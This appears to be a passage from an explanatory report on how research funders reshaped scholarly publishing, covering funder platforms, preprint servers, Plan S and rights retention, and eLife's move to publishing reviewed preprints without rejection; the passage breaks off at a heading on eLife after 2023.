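The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded in 2015, funded existing preprint servers. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York State, opened bioRxiv for biology in 2013 and helped start medRxiv for medicine in 2019. CZI has supported bioRxiv since 2017 and later began supporting medRxiv. Staff screen each manuscript before posting it, and authors need no connection to CZI.

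In March 2025 the servers' founders moved both from the laboratory to a new nonprofit, openRxiv, with its own board. CZI gave it $16 million, according to a *Nature* report relayed in Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence*. By then the two servers held more than 325,000 preprints and had over 11 million monthly readers, according to Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv*. They had become so useful to biologists that eLife had reorganised its reviewing around manuscripts already posted on them.

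CZI's grant is close in size to ORE's five-year budget, but the preprint servers carry vastly more papers. The comparison favours the servers because they don't have the costs of organising peer review. Still, a funder that mainly wants results to reach readers quickly gets far more for its money from a preprint server than from a publishing platform.

The new organisation, which BMJ Group's *openRxiv launch to sustain and expand preprint sharing* describes as independent, protects the servers from a change of plan at the laboratory. It is a charity, so an owner like Tracz cannot sell it for his own profit. But CZI remains the servers' main financial backer, and formal independence would not help much if CZI stopped funding them and nobody took its place.

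### Does a funder's own platform carry any signal?

No editor chooses between papers on Wellcome Open Research, so there is little room for the favouritism towards grantees that Kent Anderson feared at eLife. Critics of such platforms can object that publication there is almost worthless as a signal, because any grantee can get in. A hiring committee learns only that the author had a Wellcome grant, which her CV would list anyway.

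F1000 responds by pointing to the platform's uptake and citations. The uptake is real. Under its *Open access policy*, Wellcome also pays the charges at other fully open access journals, so grantees don't choose the platform merely because it is free to them. But about half of the articles are of kinds that prestigious journals rarely want. We would expect this if researchers used the platform for useful work that would not have helped their careers much anywhere, and kept their best results for selective journals. Some were also willing to publish conventional articles on the platform, and 149 of these articles appeared in 2020.

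F1000 reports an average of 11 citations per article over the platform's first five years, but this figure is harder to use because F1000 doesn't compare it with similar papers by Wellcome grantees in other journals. A fair test would match articles by year, field and type. Even a good result would show only that other scientists found the papers useful, not that the venue impressed a committee.

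So the objection is largely right about careers, but it doesn't apply to the reviews' value to people who read them. ORE's wider eligibility makes it less of a house journal but no more selective.

Preprint servers are an even weaker signal of a paper's quality than funders' platforms, yet authors have posted to them in large numbers. A biologist can send a paper to *Nature* after posting it on bioRxiv, but not after F1000 has published it on Wellcome Open Research, because journals then treat it as already published. A funder's platform therefore has to compete with journals for each paper, without the prestige that draws authors to journals.

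| Venue, late 2026 | Who owns and runs it | Who pays | Who selects | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Open Research | Wellcome's name; F1000's software and staff | Wellcome | Nobody; grantees' papers need only pass basic checks | Named experts whom authors suggest |
| Gates Open Research | Gates Foundation's name; F1000's software and staff | Gates Foundation | Nobody; same checks | Named experts whom authors suggest |
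| Open Research Europe | Funders' group governs; CERN operates | European Commission 60%, funders' group 40% | Nobody before publication; papers that pass review enter collections | Named experts |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | openRxiv, a nonprofit | CZI is the main backer | Nobody; staff screen submissions | Nobody |

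## 2018 to 2021: the rules of Plan S and the objections to them

The deposit rules of the 2000s gave readers a free copy after a delay, and the funders' own journals and platforms published only the authors who chose to use them. On 4 September 2018, eleven national research funders in Europe announced a stricter rule for all their grantees. They called their group cOAlition S and the policy Plan S. cOAlition S (2018) declared that from 2020 grantees would have to publish in open-access journals or on open-access platforms that met its criteria.

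The European Commission and the European Research Council, which funds research across the EU, supported the plan. Teytelman (2018), in *Open access will curtail profits but not quality or freedom*, counted the Commission as a twelfth funder, and cOAlition S (2025) also counts twelve founders. The main organisers were Robert-Jan Smits, the Commission's envoy for open access, and Marc Schiltz, president of the funders' association Science Europe. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation joined that November, and Smits told Science|Business that open access was approaching "a tipping point".

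### The ten principles

The funders revised their principles in 2019. In that version, which cOAlition S's *The Plan S Principles* (2019) sets out, they come to this:

1. Authors or their institutions keep the copyright and publish under an open licence, preferably the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY). It lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the article if they credit the author.
2. Funders set quality criteria for open-access journals, platforms and repositories (public archives of papers).
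3. Where a field lacks good open-access venues, funders help to create them.
4. Funders or institutions pay any publication fees, so that individual researchers do not have to.
5. Funders support various business models. Fees must match the services a publisher provides, and publishers must disclose how they set them.
6. Funders encourage universities, libraries, governments and learned societies to adopt matching policies.
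7. Books and book chapters follow on a slower timetable.
8. Funders do not support hybrid journals, except for a limited time under contracts that lead to full open access.
9. Funders monitor compliance and penalise grantees who break the rules.
10. When funders assess grant applications, they judge the work itself and ignore the journal's name and impact factor.

Most of the dispute was over hybrid journals, which are subscription journals that also sell open access to individual articles. A hybrid journal's publisher could charge a university for a subscription and also collect APCs from the grants of the university's researchers.

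Each funder would choose its own penalties. It could withhold grant money, disregard non-compliant papers when their authors next applied, or exclude the authors from future funding calls. Wellcome had threatened the first two in 2012. The funders' promise to ignore journal names applied only to their own panels.

### What the consultation changed

In November 2018, the funders published draft rules in cOAlition S's *Guidance on the Implementation of Plan S* (2018). They received more than 600 responses from over 40 countries. They released the revised plan on 31 May 2019 and explained the changes in cOAlition S's *Rationale for the Revisions Made to the Plan S Principles* (2019).

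| | Draft, November 2018 | Revision, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2020 | 1 January 2021 |
| Transformative agreements | Publishers and libraries had to sign by the end of 2021, for three years at most | Funders could contribute until the end of 2024 |
| Other subscription journals that were moving to open access | No provision | Funders would consider paying fees at "transformative journals" |
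| Caps on fees | A study would inform possible caps | Individual funders could cap what they paid; a joint cap might follow if prices were unreasonable |
| Licence | CC BY or an equally open licence | Authors could ask their funder to let them forbid adaptations |
| Formal review of the plan | To begin in 2023 | To finish by the end of 2024 |

The later start gave universities and publishers another year to negotiate. The new deadline for transformative agreements added less time than it appears to, because a three-year contract signed at the end of 2021 would have run until the end of 2024 anyway.

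The funders retreated furthest on fee caps. In September 2018 they said they would cap fees. Baeten, Eve and colleagues (2018), in *The Open Letter*, supported a cap on behalf of the Fair Open Access Alliance, which helps journals leave subscription publishing. But they warned that unless publishers also disclosed their costs, those with low costs would raise their fees to the cap. By May 2019 the funders were prioritising transparency. They wanted publishers to state separate prices for services such as peer review and copy-editing, and kept the option of a joint cap.

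cOAlition S still refused to pay ordinary hybrid fees. Some respondents had asked it to reconsider, but it replied that it had seen no evidence that hybrid journals delivered full and immediate open access outside transformative agreements. The revision did give repositories a larger role. The September announcement had mentioned only open-access journals and platforms, but the opening sentence of the 2019 principles also allowed publication in a subscription journal if the author immediately put a free copy in a repository.

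### One accepted paper, four routes

Suppose a chemist at a Dutch university has a grant under a 2021 call from the Dutch research council, a member of the coalition, and a subscription journal has accepted her paper. Her options now depend mostly on contracts that other people have signed.

Full open access is the simplest route, but in practice authors have to choose it before they submit, and she has already submitted. To switch now, she would have to withdraw the paper, submit it to a journal or platform where every article is free to read, and go through peer review again. Her funder would pay the APC.

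Her university may have a transformative agreement with the publisher. If it covers this journal, the publisher makes the version of record free under CC BY and does not bill her. Her funder may help pay for the agreement but does not have to.

If her university has no such agreement, the journal itself might be a transformative journal, meaning its publisher has committed to gradually increase the share of open-access articles, reduce subscription charges as the fees come in, and make the whole journal open by an agreed date. Her funder may then pay the APC, and the version of record is free to read. The 2019 text described this option only in outline and set no numerical targets.

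If neither arrangement exists, she can deposit her accepted manuscript in a repository on the day of publication, under CC BY, while the journal keeps its own version behind the paywall. Her funder pays the publisher nothing. A preprint alone would not be enough, because the funders wanted readers to have the peer-reviewed version. She may also buy open access from the journal with money from another source, since the funders refused only to pay hybrid fees themselves.

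The repository route made it easier for the funders to refuse a high price. cOAlition S's *Which licences are compliant with Plan S?* (2020) explains that they preferred to make the version of record open access, since the publisher corrects it when someone finds an error, but that insisting on it would have meant paying whatever the publisher asked.

Many subscription publishers made authors wait before releasing an accepted manuscript. Older funder policies had allowed such delays, but Plan S did not, so an author who signed a journal's usual contract might have been unable to comply.

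### How rights retention works

The funders responded with the Rights Retention Strategy, which they announced in July 2020. An author (or her employer) normally owns the copyright in a manuscript until she signs it over to a publisher after acceptance. Under the strategy, she licenses the manuscript to the public before then, so the publisher receives the copyright with that licence attached. Coventry University tells its researchers that the legal basis is the contract-law principle of prior notice.

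cOAlition S's *Rights Retention Strategy* gives funders two ways to arrange this. Under a "prior licence", the grantee licenses all future accepted manuscripts to the public when the grant begins. Wellcome chose this and applied it to existing as well as new grants. Under a "prior obligation", the grantee only promises to license each paper. That seems the weaker form, because no public licence exists until the author grants one, but the coalition maintained that either would take precedence over a later publishing contract.

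The author then tells the journal in her submission, which must name the funder and grant and state that she "has applied a CC BY public copyright licence" to any accepted manuscript that results. The submitted draft does not need the licence. Eglen (2021) pointed out in *Primer on the Rights Retention Strategy* that any author can do the same, with or without a grant from the coalition.

The coalition's office also wrote to about 150 publishers, who between them published most of its grantees' articles, so that they could not easily claim ignorance. A publisher who receives a manuscript with the notice has several options:

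- It can agree. The Royal Society and the Microbiology Society already let all authors share accepted manuscripts in this way.
- It can refuse to consider the paper. cOAlition S (2021) accepted that publishers were free to do this and asked them to say so in advance, so that it could warn authors.
- It can steer the author towards a fee. Aberystwyth University's *Rights Retention* describes journals that ask grantees to agree to an APC at submission, and others that insist the manuscript and the published article must carry the same licence. The university knew of no journal that refused outright to consider such papers, and told authors that their funder would not pay these charges.
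- It can accept the paper, give the author a contract that forbids immediate deposit, and later demand that the repository remove the manuscript.

If a publisher wanted a repository to remove a paper, the support the repository could expect depended largely on what the author had told the publisher. If she had named her funder but forgotten to mention the licence, the coalition would help, because publishers already knew the funder's terms. The coalition conceded that if she had mentioned neither, a funder would probably not encourage the repository to resist a determined publisher.

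These were the coalition's own views of the law. Even if the public licence survives and the free copy stays available, an author who signs a contract that forbids immediate deposit has made incompatible promises to her funder and her publisher. A young researcher may not want to argue about this with a journal that has just accepted her best paper.

### The open letter on academic freedom and careers

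On 5 November 2018 more than 600 researchers published an open letter, *Reaction of Researchers to Plan S*. They supported open access but thought the plan went too far. By their estimate, it would close off more than 85 per cent of existing journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and the journals of the American Chemical Society. They expected the United States and Asia to stay out, which would split science into two systems and make joint papers difficult. Students might avoid the Netherlands or Sweden if a doctorate there meant not publishing in the journals that committees elsewhere look for.

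By January 2019 the letter had nearly 1,600 signatures, according to a reader's comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Plan S* (2019). A letter on the other side, *Open Letter in Support of Funder Open Publishing Mandates* (2018), had nearly 1,900. It appeared on the website of Michael Eisen, a co-founder of PLOS, and its signatories accepted that mandates might limit their choice of journal in the short term. The totals are weak evidence of what researchers in general thought, since only people with strong views sign such letters.

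Baeten and colleagues replied that there was no ban. Smits had said several times that grantees could publish in a hybrid journal if they deposited a free copy immediately, and the draft rules confirmed this later in November. Still, the critics had good reason to worry about particular journals. Baeten and colleagues named Emerald and SAGE as examples of publishers that allowed immediate deposit, but the chemists were worried about other publishers' journals. Until rights retention arrived in 2020, grantees had no reliable way under the repository rule to publish in a journal that required a delay before deposit.

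Both sides of the argument about academic freedom relied on old definitions. A 1997 UNESCO recommendation states that academics should be free to publish in "books, journals and databases of their own choice". In *Academic freedom and responsibility* (Occam's Typewriter, 2018), the scientist Stephen Curry noted that a later paragraph of the same document defines academic freedom without mentioning the choice of venue. He thought its drafters were mainly concerned about political interference. That is a rather generous reading of an explicit phrase, but his comparison with equipment is more persuasive. British funders require researchers to get several quotations before buying an expensive instrument, and Curry had never heard anyone call this a violation of academic freedom. In Germany the question was partly legal. A reader told Curry that law professors there were challenging a University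 of Konstanz rule that only required researchers to deposit a copy of their work.

Baeten and colleagues added that nobody forces researchers to accept a grant. This is true of grants from a private foundation but less convincing for those from a national research council, which may be the only large source of funds in a scientist's field.

The objection about careers was harder to answer. The funders promised to ignore journal names when judging applicants and urged universities to do the same, but a postdoctoral researcher from Utrecht might apply for a job in Boston, where the hiring committee has made no such promise. Rights retention helps her more than any such promise, because she can keep submitting to the journals the committee respects, provided those journals will consider her paper.

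### Author fees and learned societies

The signatories of the open letter also made the familiar objections that APCs shut out authors without money and reward publishers for accepting more papers. The November draft required open-access journals to waive fees for authors from low-income countries and discount them for authors from middle-income countries. In 2019 the coalition was still writing guidelines on waivers. It pointed out that it also supported diamond journals, and that transformative agreements spared authors an individual bill. Those agreements help only authors whose institutions have signed one.

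In *Feedback to Coalition S on Plan S Implementation Guidelines*, one group of respondents urged the funders to promote diamond journals over those that charge authors, rather than stay neutral between business models. The funders stayed neutral, which in practice favoured publishers that already had a fee system. In June 2019 the open letter's organisers welcomed the extra year but repeated their opposition to fees in *Researchers reject APC-based OA publishing as promoted by Plan S*. The coalition came to share part of this concern, acknowledging in 2025 that APCs had made "persistent equity issues" more visible.

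Baeten and colleagues expected total costs to fall. They cited an average of about $3,800 paid per article by subscribers worldwide and calculated that a $2,000 cap would almost halve it. Their argument depended on a firm cap, which the revised plan did not contain.

Learned societies use journal income to fund their other activities. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a contributor from the American Mathematical Society asked how the society could otherwise keep up its prizes, education and support for young researchers. Baeten and colleagues thought it odd that library budgets should pay for such activities. They also noted that some societies earned a lot from the hybrid model. The American Chemical Society, for example, charged non-members whose university did not subscribe $4,000 for immediate open access and another $1,000 for a CC BY licence.

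Baeten and colleagues gave two examples to show that journals could change without losing their standing. The editors of the linguistics journal *Lingua* left Elsevier and founded *Glossa*, and the editors of a mathematics journal left Springer in the same way. Both groups took their journal's reputation with them. But they were leaving commercial publishers, so their success doesn't show how a society could replace the income from a journal it owns. Baeten and colleagues suggested that funders could let societies keep the difference between the cap and their costs, but this again depended on having a cap. The coalition promised model contracts for small societies, and Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, helped commission a study of other business models.

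### Publishers against rights retention

On 3 February 2021, STM, the publishers' trade association, released a joint statement against rights retention. Chemistry World's *Dozens of publishers oppose key provision in open access Plan S* reported more than 50 signatories, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and the American Chemical Society. The signatories said they supported open access but could not survive if every coalition paper had an immediate free substitute, because libraries would stop subscribing and authors would have no reason to pay for an open version of record. They also feared that readers would rely on accepted manuscripts that nobody corrects, and wanted each journal to decide what authors could post.

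cOAlition S answered the same day that researchers do the peer review as volunteers. It added that authors had long posted final manuscripts on arXiv at around the time of publication, with no visible harm to publishers' income. This is useful evidence from the fields that use arXiv, though it can't show what would happen in medicine. A simpler reason to doubt the publishers' forecast is that a library can't cancel a journal because a small fraction of its articles are free elsewhere. The damage would become serious only if most authors retained their rights.

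### The coalition's share of the world's papers

Thirteen of Europe's 43 major national research funders had signed up by November 2018, according to the Association of American Publishers. If European authors write about 30 per cent of the world's papers, and if these funders were of average size and supported every paper in their countries, the coalition would have covered about 9 per cent of world output (0.30 × 13/43). Many papers have no grant, which lowers the figure. Including Wellcome, Gates and the European Commission raises it, as does the rule that a paper counts if even one of its grants comes from a member. A range of 5 to 10 per cent seems reasonable.

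Suppose the coalition is negotiating with the publisher of a subscription journal that publishes 1,000 papers a year, 70 of them from coalition grantees, and earns the $3,800 average on each, or $3.8 million in total. If the journal switched to full open access at $2,000 a paper, the coalition would guarantee only $140,000 of its income. The publisher would have to collect the rest from 930 authors whose funders had promised nothing, and even if they all paid, revenue would fall by almost half. If the publisher ignores Plan S, it risks losing 70 papers, which it can replace with others it would have rejected. It could not replace 600 papers that way, because libraries would notice that most of the journal's papers were missing.

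How much a grantee loses by giving up a famous journal also depends on the share of authors who have to do the same, because of the collective action problem that defeated the PLOS boycott. When only 7 per cent of authors leave, hiring committees still value the journal's name. If most authors had to leave together, committees would need to look elsewhere for signs of quality.

The coalition's share varied widely around the average. It was probably much higher in a British biomedical journal than in an American chemistry journal, so some publishers had more to lose. European universities could also bargain with their subscription budgets, so transformative agreements could put more pressure on publishers than the funders' grants alone. Because the overall share was low, publishers could tolerate the few manuscripts made free by rights retention, but they could also turn those authors away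 if they were willing to lose some good papers to a rival.

More members would have strengthened the coalition, provided they all applied the same terms. In February 2020 UKRI, one of the founders, said it was considering paying for hybrid journals whether or not they were moving to full open access. An expert quoted in Research Professional News' *Plan S champion calls on funder to keep ‘in line with guidance’* warned of a "huge blow" to the plan. Publishers would have had less reason to convert hybrid journals to full open access if one of the coalition's biggest members still paid for them.

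## 2020 to 2023: eLife stops accepting and rejecting reviewed papers

Plan S dealt with who could read a paper and what a publisher could charge for it. Journals still chose the papers, and hiring committees still looked at the journals' names. eLife's funders had their own journal, so they could change how it chose papers without bargaining with a publisher. Michael Eisen, the PLOS co-founder, succeeded Randy Schekman as editor-in-chief in 2019. Over the next four years, eLife stopped reviewing anything but preprints, then stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review.

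### The 2018 trial

eLife had tested the idea before Eisen became editor. In *A new twist on peer review* (June 2018), Patterson and Schekman launched a trial in which authors decided how to respond to their reviewers. eLife promised to publish every paper in the trial that its editors sent out for review, together with the reviews, the authors' reply and an editor's rating of how well the authors had dealt with the criticism. At the time eLife was rejecting about 45 per cent of the papers it reviewed, and the great majority of those later appeared in other peer-reviewed journals.

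Authors entered 313 papers in the trial over six weeks, and eLife compared them with 665 papers in its regular process. Editors sent 22 per cent of the trial papers out for review, against about 30 per cent of the others. But eLife eventually accepted a larger share of the trial papers (20.8 per cent against 14.9 per cent), because editors could not reject them after review. Of the 65 trial papers accepted by August 2019, editors judged that 57 had dealt with every issue the reviewers raised and that only two still had major problems.

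Eisen thought the editors had sent out fewer papers because they knew eLife would have to publish whatever they chose. The trial was supposed to make the journal's name matter less, but he concluded that it was "doubling down on the journal brand". He did not think this particular process was right for eLife. Three years later he introduced a system with the same promise to publish everything the editors sent for review.

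### Reviewing only preprints

By late 2020, nearly 70 per cent of the papers under review at eLife were already on a preprint server. That December, *Implementing a "publish, then review" model of publishing* (Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues, 2020) argued that eLife was no longer really a publisher, because its authors were publishing their own work and eLife was reviewing it afterwards.

From then on eLife posted any paper it was about to review to bioRxiv or medRxiv, unless it was already public. For the first six months authors could opt out if they explained why. After that eLife planned to review only preprints, with rare exceptions. Reviewers also had to write a public version of every review, addressed to readers instead of the authors.

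eLife went on selecting papers, because its editors recognised that authors' careers still depended on journal names. They described acceptance as a sort of badge on a paper that was already published. If they rejected a paper, the authors could delay the public review until another journal had published the work, so that a critical review would not spoil its chances there. The editors said they would keep selecting papers "for the foreseeable future", which turned out to be less than two years.

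On 20 October 2022 eLife announced the second step. From 31 January 2023, it would publish every paper it reviewed. Editors would still choose which papers to review, but some reports made the change sound more drastic. Akst wrote in *Why eLife Is Doing Away with Rejections* that the journal would post submitted preprints regardless of their quality.

### One paper through the new process

When a scientist submits a preprint to eLife, a senior editor discusses with a few reviewing editors whether to review it. *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review* (Behrens, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) lists what they consider: whether the work is of substantial interest, whether they can find good reviewers, and whether the reviews would be valuable to other scientists. A controversial paper may qualify on the last ground even if nobody thinks it is the best submission. If the editors decline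 to review the paper, the scientist has to submit it elsewhere, as after a desk rejection at any journal.

If the editors decide to have the paper reviewed, the author pays a fee, which eLife waives for authors who cannot afford it. eLife cut the fee from $3,000 to $2,000 when it introduced the new system and has since raised it to $3,750. Each reviewer writes a public review of the paper's strengths and weaknesses and recommends improvements. The editor and reviewers then confer, as eLife's reviewers always have, but they now use the discussion to write a short eLife Assessment. eLife publishes the manuscript, the assessment, the reviews and any reply from the authors as a Reviewed Preprint.

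What happens next is up to the biologist. Eisen and colleagues describe several options:

- She can revise the paper. If the editor thinks the changes justify it, the reviewers read it again, and eLife publishes a new version with an updated assessment. The same permanent link leads readers to the latest version.
- She can declare the current version to be the version of record. eLife first checks, among other things, that the data and code are available and that the ethics statements are complete. Many databases, including PubMed, index only this version.
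- She can leave the Reviewed Preprint as it is.
- She can send the paper to another journal, even while eLife is still reviewing it. eLife claims no control over the paper, although most other journals refuse papers that are under consideration elsewhere.

The lower fee did not necessarily reduce eLife's income. eLife had previously charged only for accepted papers, so if it rejected 45 per cent of papers after review, a $3,000 fee brought in an average of $1,650 per reviewed paper (0.55 × $3,000). The new fee brought in $2,000 per reviewed paper, before waivers. A reader commenting on the blog post *Great news from next year eLife is eliminating accept reject decisions* (2023) noticed this and expected revenue to rise as selectivity fell.

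### The vocabulary of an eLife Assessment

Editors and reviewers rate each paper on two scales. eLife drew the terms for these scales from summaries its reviewers had written for more than 2,000 preprints. The table lists the terms for each scale from highest to lowest.

| Scale | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of findings | Landmark | Profound implications; likely to have widespread influence |
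| | Fundamental | Substantially advances understanding of major questions |
| | Important | Has implications beyond a single subfield |
| | Valuable | Has implications for a subfield |
| | Useful | Focused importance and scope |
| Strength of evidence | Exceptional | Exemplary use of existing approaches; sets new standards for a field |
| | Compelling | More rigorous than the current state of the art |
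| | Convincing | Appropriate, validated methods in line with the state of the art |
| | Solid | Broadly supports the claims, with only minor weaknesses |
| | Incomplete | Only partly supports the main claims |
| | Inadequate | Does not support the main claims |

One of eLife's hypothetical examples is a study that measures the force on chromosomes during cell division. The assessment calls the study important because both cell biologists and biophysicists could use it. It calls the new measuring method compelling and the theoretical analysis incomplete. A biophysicist can therefore adopt the method with some confidence but knows to be careful about building on the theory.

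Under the old process, the editors would have had to accept or reject the paper as a whole. They might have asked for better theory, if the authors could supply it within about two months, or rejected the paper despite its good method. Now the authors can strengthen the theory and ask for a new assessment, which might replace "incomplete" with "solid". They can also leave the paper as it is and publish a version of record still labelled "incomplete".

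Many readers do not understand the labels as eLife intended. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies from 0 to 100 per cent on the basis of these phrases. Only 20 per cent put the significance terms in the intended order. According to preLights' *Finding the right words to evaluate research*, 15 per cent did so for the strength-of-evidence terms, and readers most often confused terms in the middle of the scale, such as "important" and "valuable". The test was strict, since swapping two neighbouring terms counted as a failure. But more than 60 per cent of the same people passed it on both scales with the researchers' own alternative vocabulary, so the failures were mostly due to eLife's choice of words.

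### Eisen's case against the accept/reject decision

Eisen and colleagues argued that simply accepting or rejecting a paper discards most of what its reviewers learned. A careful reviewer identifies which parts of a paper are sound, which are doubtful and which questions remain open, but a reader of the published article usually learns only that a journal accepted it. Eisen and colleagues also argued that the decision gives reviewers too much power, because their suggestions become conditions of publication. Authors then run experiments they think are pointless and remove ideas they believe in.

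A journal could fix part of this by publishing its reviews while still rejecting papers, as eLife did in 2021 and 2022. Eisen answered that people don't use the reviews when they can go by the journal's name. eLife had published its decision letters since it opened, and he saw little sign that readers relied on them, though he admitted that the letters were written for authors. Reviewers' power is harder to limit without ending rejection, because a reviewer who can get a paper rejected can always insist on another experiment.

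The second premise was that serial rejection wastes work. Suppose a journal reviews 1,000 papers, with three reports on each, and rejects 45 per cent of them. Readers never see the 1,350 reports on the rejected papers. Most of those papers then go to another journal, which has to find three more reviewers for each, and most are eventually published. Some authors use the first reports to improve the paper before they submit it again, but authors can also ignore them and hope for more lenient reviewers. Under the new system, the first reviews stay attached to the paper.

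The third premise was the familiar complaint that committees judge scientists by which journals they publish in. Eisen and colleagues added that bias, fashion and chance influence which papers editors choose, so researchers try to publish in famous journals when they could be doing work that lasts.

Many of eLife's critics would have agreed with all of this. But one journal cannot change what hiring committees look for, any more than one author can. Eisen and colleagues thought eLife was in a unique position to try, because its independent funding let it take steps that others feared. That funding protected the journal if authors stayed away, but it did not help authors applying for jobs at universities that still judged them by where they had published.

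### Dissent among the editors

eLife's editors did not all agree with the plan. After *Nature* published a feature about the journal on 17 March 2023, eLife's board answered with a public letter. It acknowledged "divergent perspectives" in the journal's community and conceded that adapting to the new process took up people's time.

The board gave no numbers, so it is unclear how many editors were opposed. Those who were had some power, because eLife needed them to find reviewers and write the assessments.

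The board wrote that it, and not any individual employee, had made the decision, and that it accepted responsibility for the risks. It had decided in 2020 that the journal needed to change, and it promised to publish data on submissions. The board kept the new model even when it later replaced Eisen, whose approach to leadership and social media it considered divisive, according to eLife.

In Upstream's *eLife Reviewed Preprints*, Fiona Hutton, eLife's head of publishing, described a board of funders who wanted the system to change. The dissenting editors were therefore arguing with the journal's funders as well as with Eisen. The founders had left decisions about papers to the editors. The board decided that editors would still choose which papers to review but would no longer reject papers after review.

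HHMI gave the clearest support. It said it "enthusiastically supports" the new model and would treat a preprint reviewed by eLife as a valid and improved form of peer-reviewed article. It also wanted to stop relying on journal names when assessing its own scientists. This mattered to those scientists because HHMI decides whether to renew their funding.

The other funders' support is less specific. *Research Funders Invest in 'Publish, Then Review' Model For Science Publishing* (Price, 2021) reports that in December 2021 the Wellcome Trust, the Max Planck Society and the Wallenberg Foundation joined HHMI in extending their funding so that eLife could review and curate preprints. eLife announced the end of rejection after review ten months later, so their funding is evidence that they backed public reviewing, but not necessarily that they backed ending rejection. Wellcome, however, already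 accepted reviewed preprints as evidence of a scientist's output.

### Selection at the editor's desk

Many critics said that eLife had only moved the decision to the stage when editors choose which papers to send for review. The blog post *eLife's new publishing policy* called that choice opaque and biased, and complained that authors had no recourse when editors got it wrong. A reader of *Great news from next year eLife is eliminating accept reject decisions* wondered whether editors were qualified to choose without advice from reviewers.

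Behrens and colleagues replied that good reviewers are scarce, so eLife has to choose which papers to review, and that several editors discuss each paper. They also argued that deciding which papers are worth reviewing is different from deciding which are best. The difference is small in practice, because an editor who asks whether a paper is of "substantial interest" is asking much the same question as an editor at any selective journal.

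On the other hand, the new system kept the first decision, on whether to send a paper for review, and most rejections already happened there. In 2018 eLife turned away about 70 per cent of regular submissions at that stage. If it rejected 45 per cent of the rest after review, the rejections that the new system ended had affected only about 13 or 14 per cent of all submissions.

The 2018 trial suggests how this affects younger scientists. Editors sent a smaller share of papers for review than in the regular process, by 7 percentage points for early-career senior authors and 15 points for mid-career ones. Yet early-career authors had 22 per cent of their trial papers accepted, against 14 per cent in the regular process, because they no longer faced rejection after review. Late-career authors had the highest acceptance rate in the trial, at 32 per cent. The groups were small and authors had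 chosen to take part, so these differences may not mean much.

### Weak papers with a journal's name

Journalology's *Gatekeeping* pointed out that the change oddly lets authors turn a paper into a version of record even if the reviewers think it is fundamentally flawed. The post *eLife’s new publishing policy* predicted that readers would assume any eLife paper was important, whatever the assessment said. eLife wanted to take power from journals and keep the focus on the science, according to Swarajya's *A science journal sets about changing the publishing paradigm*. But eLife's name was still likely to impress readers, because the editors still chose papers for how interesting they were.

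Later figures show how often papers with weak evidence are published. In *Comparing eLife Assessments across revisions*, Adamson followed 2,051 papers from their first assessment to the version of record. Reviewers initially rated the evidence incomplete in 475 of them and inadequate in 41, together about a quarter. After revision, 77 per cent of the incomplete papers and 80 per cent of the inadequate ones had a better rating. Another 74 papers became versions of record without revision, but none of those had been rated inadequate.

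By the same figures, at least 130 papers, or about 6 per cent, became versions of record while still rated incomplete or inadequate. The problem may be somewhat larger, because Adamson, who works for eLife, left out 516 papers whose authors had not declared a version of record by the end of 2025. Some of these papers may have stalled because their authors couldn't fix them.

Most papers that eLife used to reject after review were published elsewhere, usually without the critical reports, so rejecting these papers would not have kept them out of the literature. An expert who opens one of the 130 on eLife's site will see the warning at once, but it doesn't appear on the author's CV, where the citation looks the same for an inadequate paper as for a landmark one.

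### What early-career scientists stood to lose or gain

The virologist Paul Bieniasz defended selectivity in *Destroying eLife's reputation for selectivity does not serve science*, published in Times Higher Education. His laboratory had published seven papers in eLife, which he regarded as a place for very good work that was not flashy enough for *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*. Mulvany quoted a critic's remark that the same work in a lower-tier journal might not have given an author "the same career-defining boost". Mulvany replied that, with tens of thousands of journals, it was fair to let one try something different.

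That answer is reasonable for an author who has yet to choose a journal, but it doesn't help a postdoctoral researcher who published in eLife in 2021 and now has to explain to a committee that the journal was selective then. Few of the remaining selective journals were run by working scientists, which had been the reason for founding eLife.

Some early-career researchers supported the change. Fifteen current and former members of eLife's early-career advisory group, whom eLife paid a small amount for that role, wrote *eLife's new model and its impact on science communication* (Urban, De Niz and colleagues, 2022). They pointed out that most young scientists are on fixed-term contracts and may have to apply for their next job before a journal has finished with their paper. A Reviewed Preprint gives them an expert opinion to cite much sooner. It can also help someone whose experiment found nothing,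 since reviewers can call the evidence convincing even if the result is of limited significance.

They worried that the editors' initial selection of papers would favour authors with connections, and wanted clear rules to prevent this. They also knew that many young researchers feared a bad public review would follow them for years, although they expected eLife's consultation between reviewers to keep the criticism constructive. They asked established scientists, including eLife's own editors, to set an example by submitting their own manuscripts to the new process, because those scientists were in a privileged position.

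Whether young authors gain or lose depends largely on who is judging them. EMBO, a European organisation of life scientists, already counted a first-author reviewed preprint as a publication when deciding who was eligible for its postdoctoral fellowships, so authors lost nothing there. A university that looks up impact factors would have no use for eLife's assessment, and eLife has since lost its impact factor. Other committees might rate a strong paper more highly than before, because "fundamental" and "compelling" are higher praise than "published in eLife", but only if they read the assessment and understand the terms.

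### Why eLife did not start a second journal

eLife could have tested the new system on a separate journal and left the old one alone. The board considered this and decided to change eLife itself. A new title would have had no reputation, so good authors would have had little reason to submit to it, and poor results would have been hard to interpret. The editors had also learned from an earlier, optional scheme for reviewing preprints that most reviewers kept writing in their usual way when only a few papers were involved. They concluded that they had to "go all in".

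These are good reasons to convert a whole journal, but some of the harm fell on people who had not agreed to it, such as authors with several eLife papers on their CVs. The interviewer in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Innovation at eLife* (2022) thought publishing needed radical experiments like this one whether or not they succeeded. That view is easier for an observer to accept than for one of those authors.

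Moving the whole journal to the new process also made the results harder to judge. The 2018 trial had a comparison group, although authors chose which group to join. In March 2023 eLife was still running the old and new processes side by side, which might have allowed a better comparison if editors had assigned papers to them at random. The board described the overlap as temporary and said Reviewed Preprints were the journal's long-term future.

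## 2023 to 2026: what happened to eLife afterwards

### The first year

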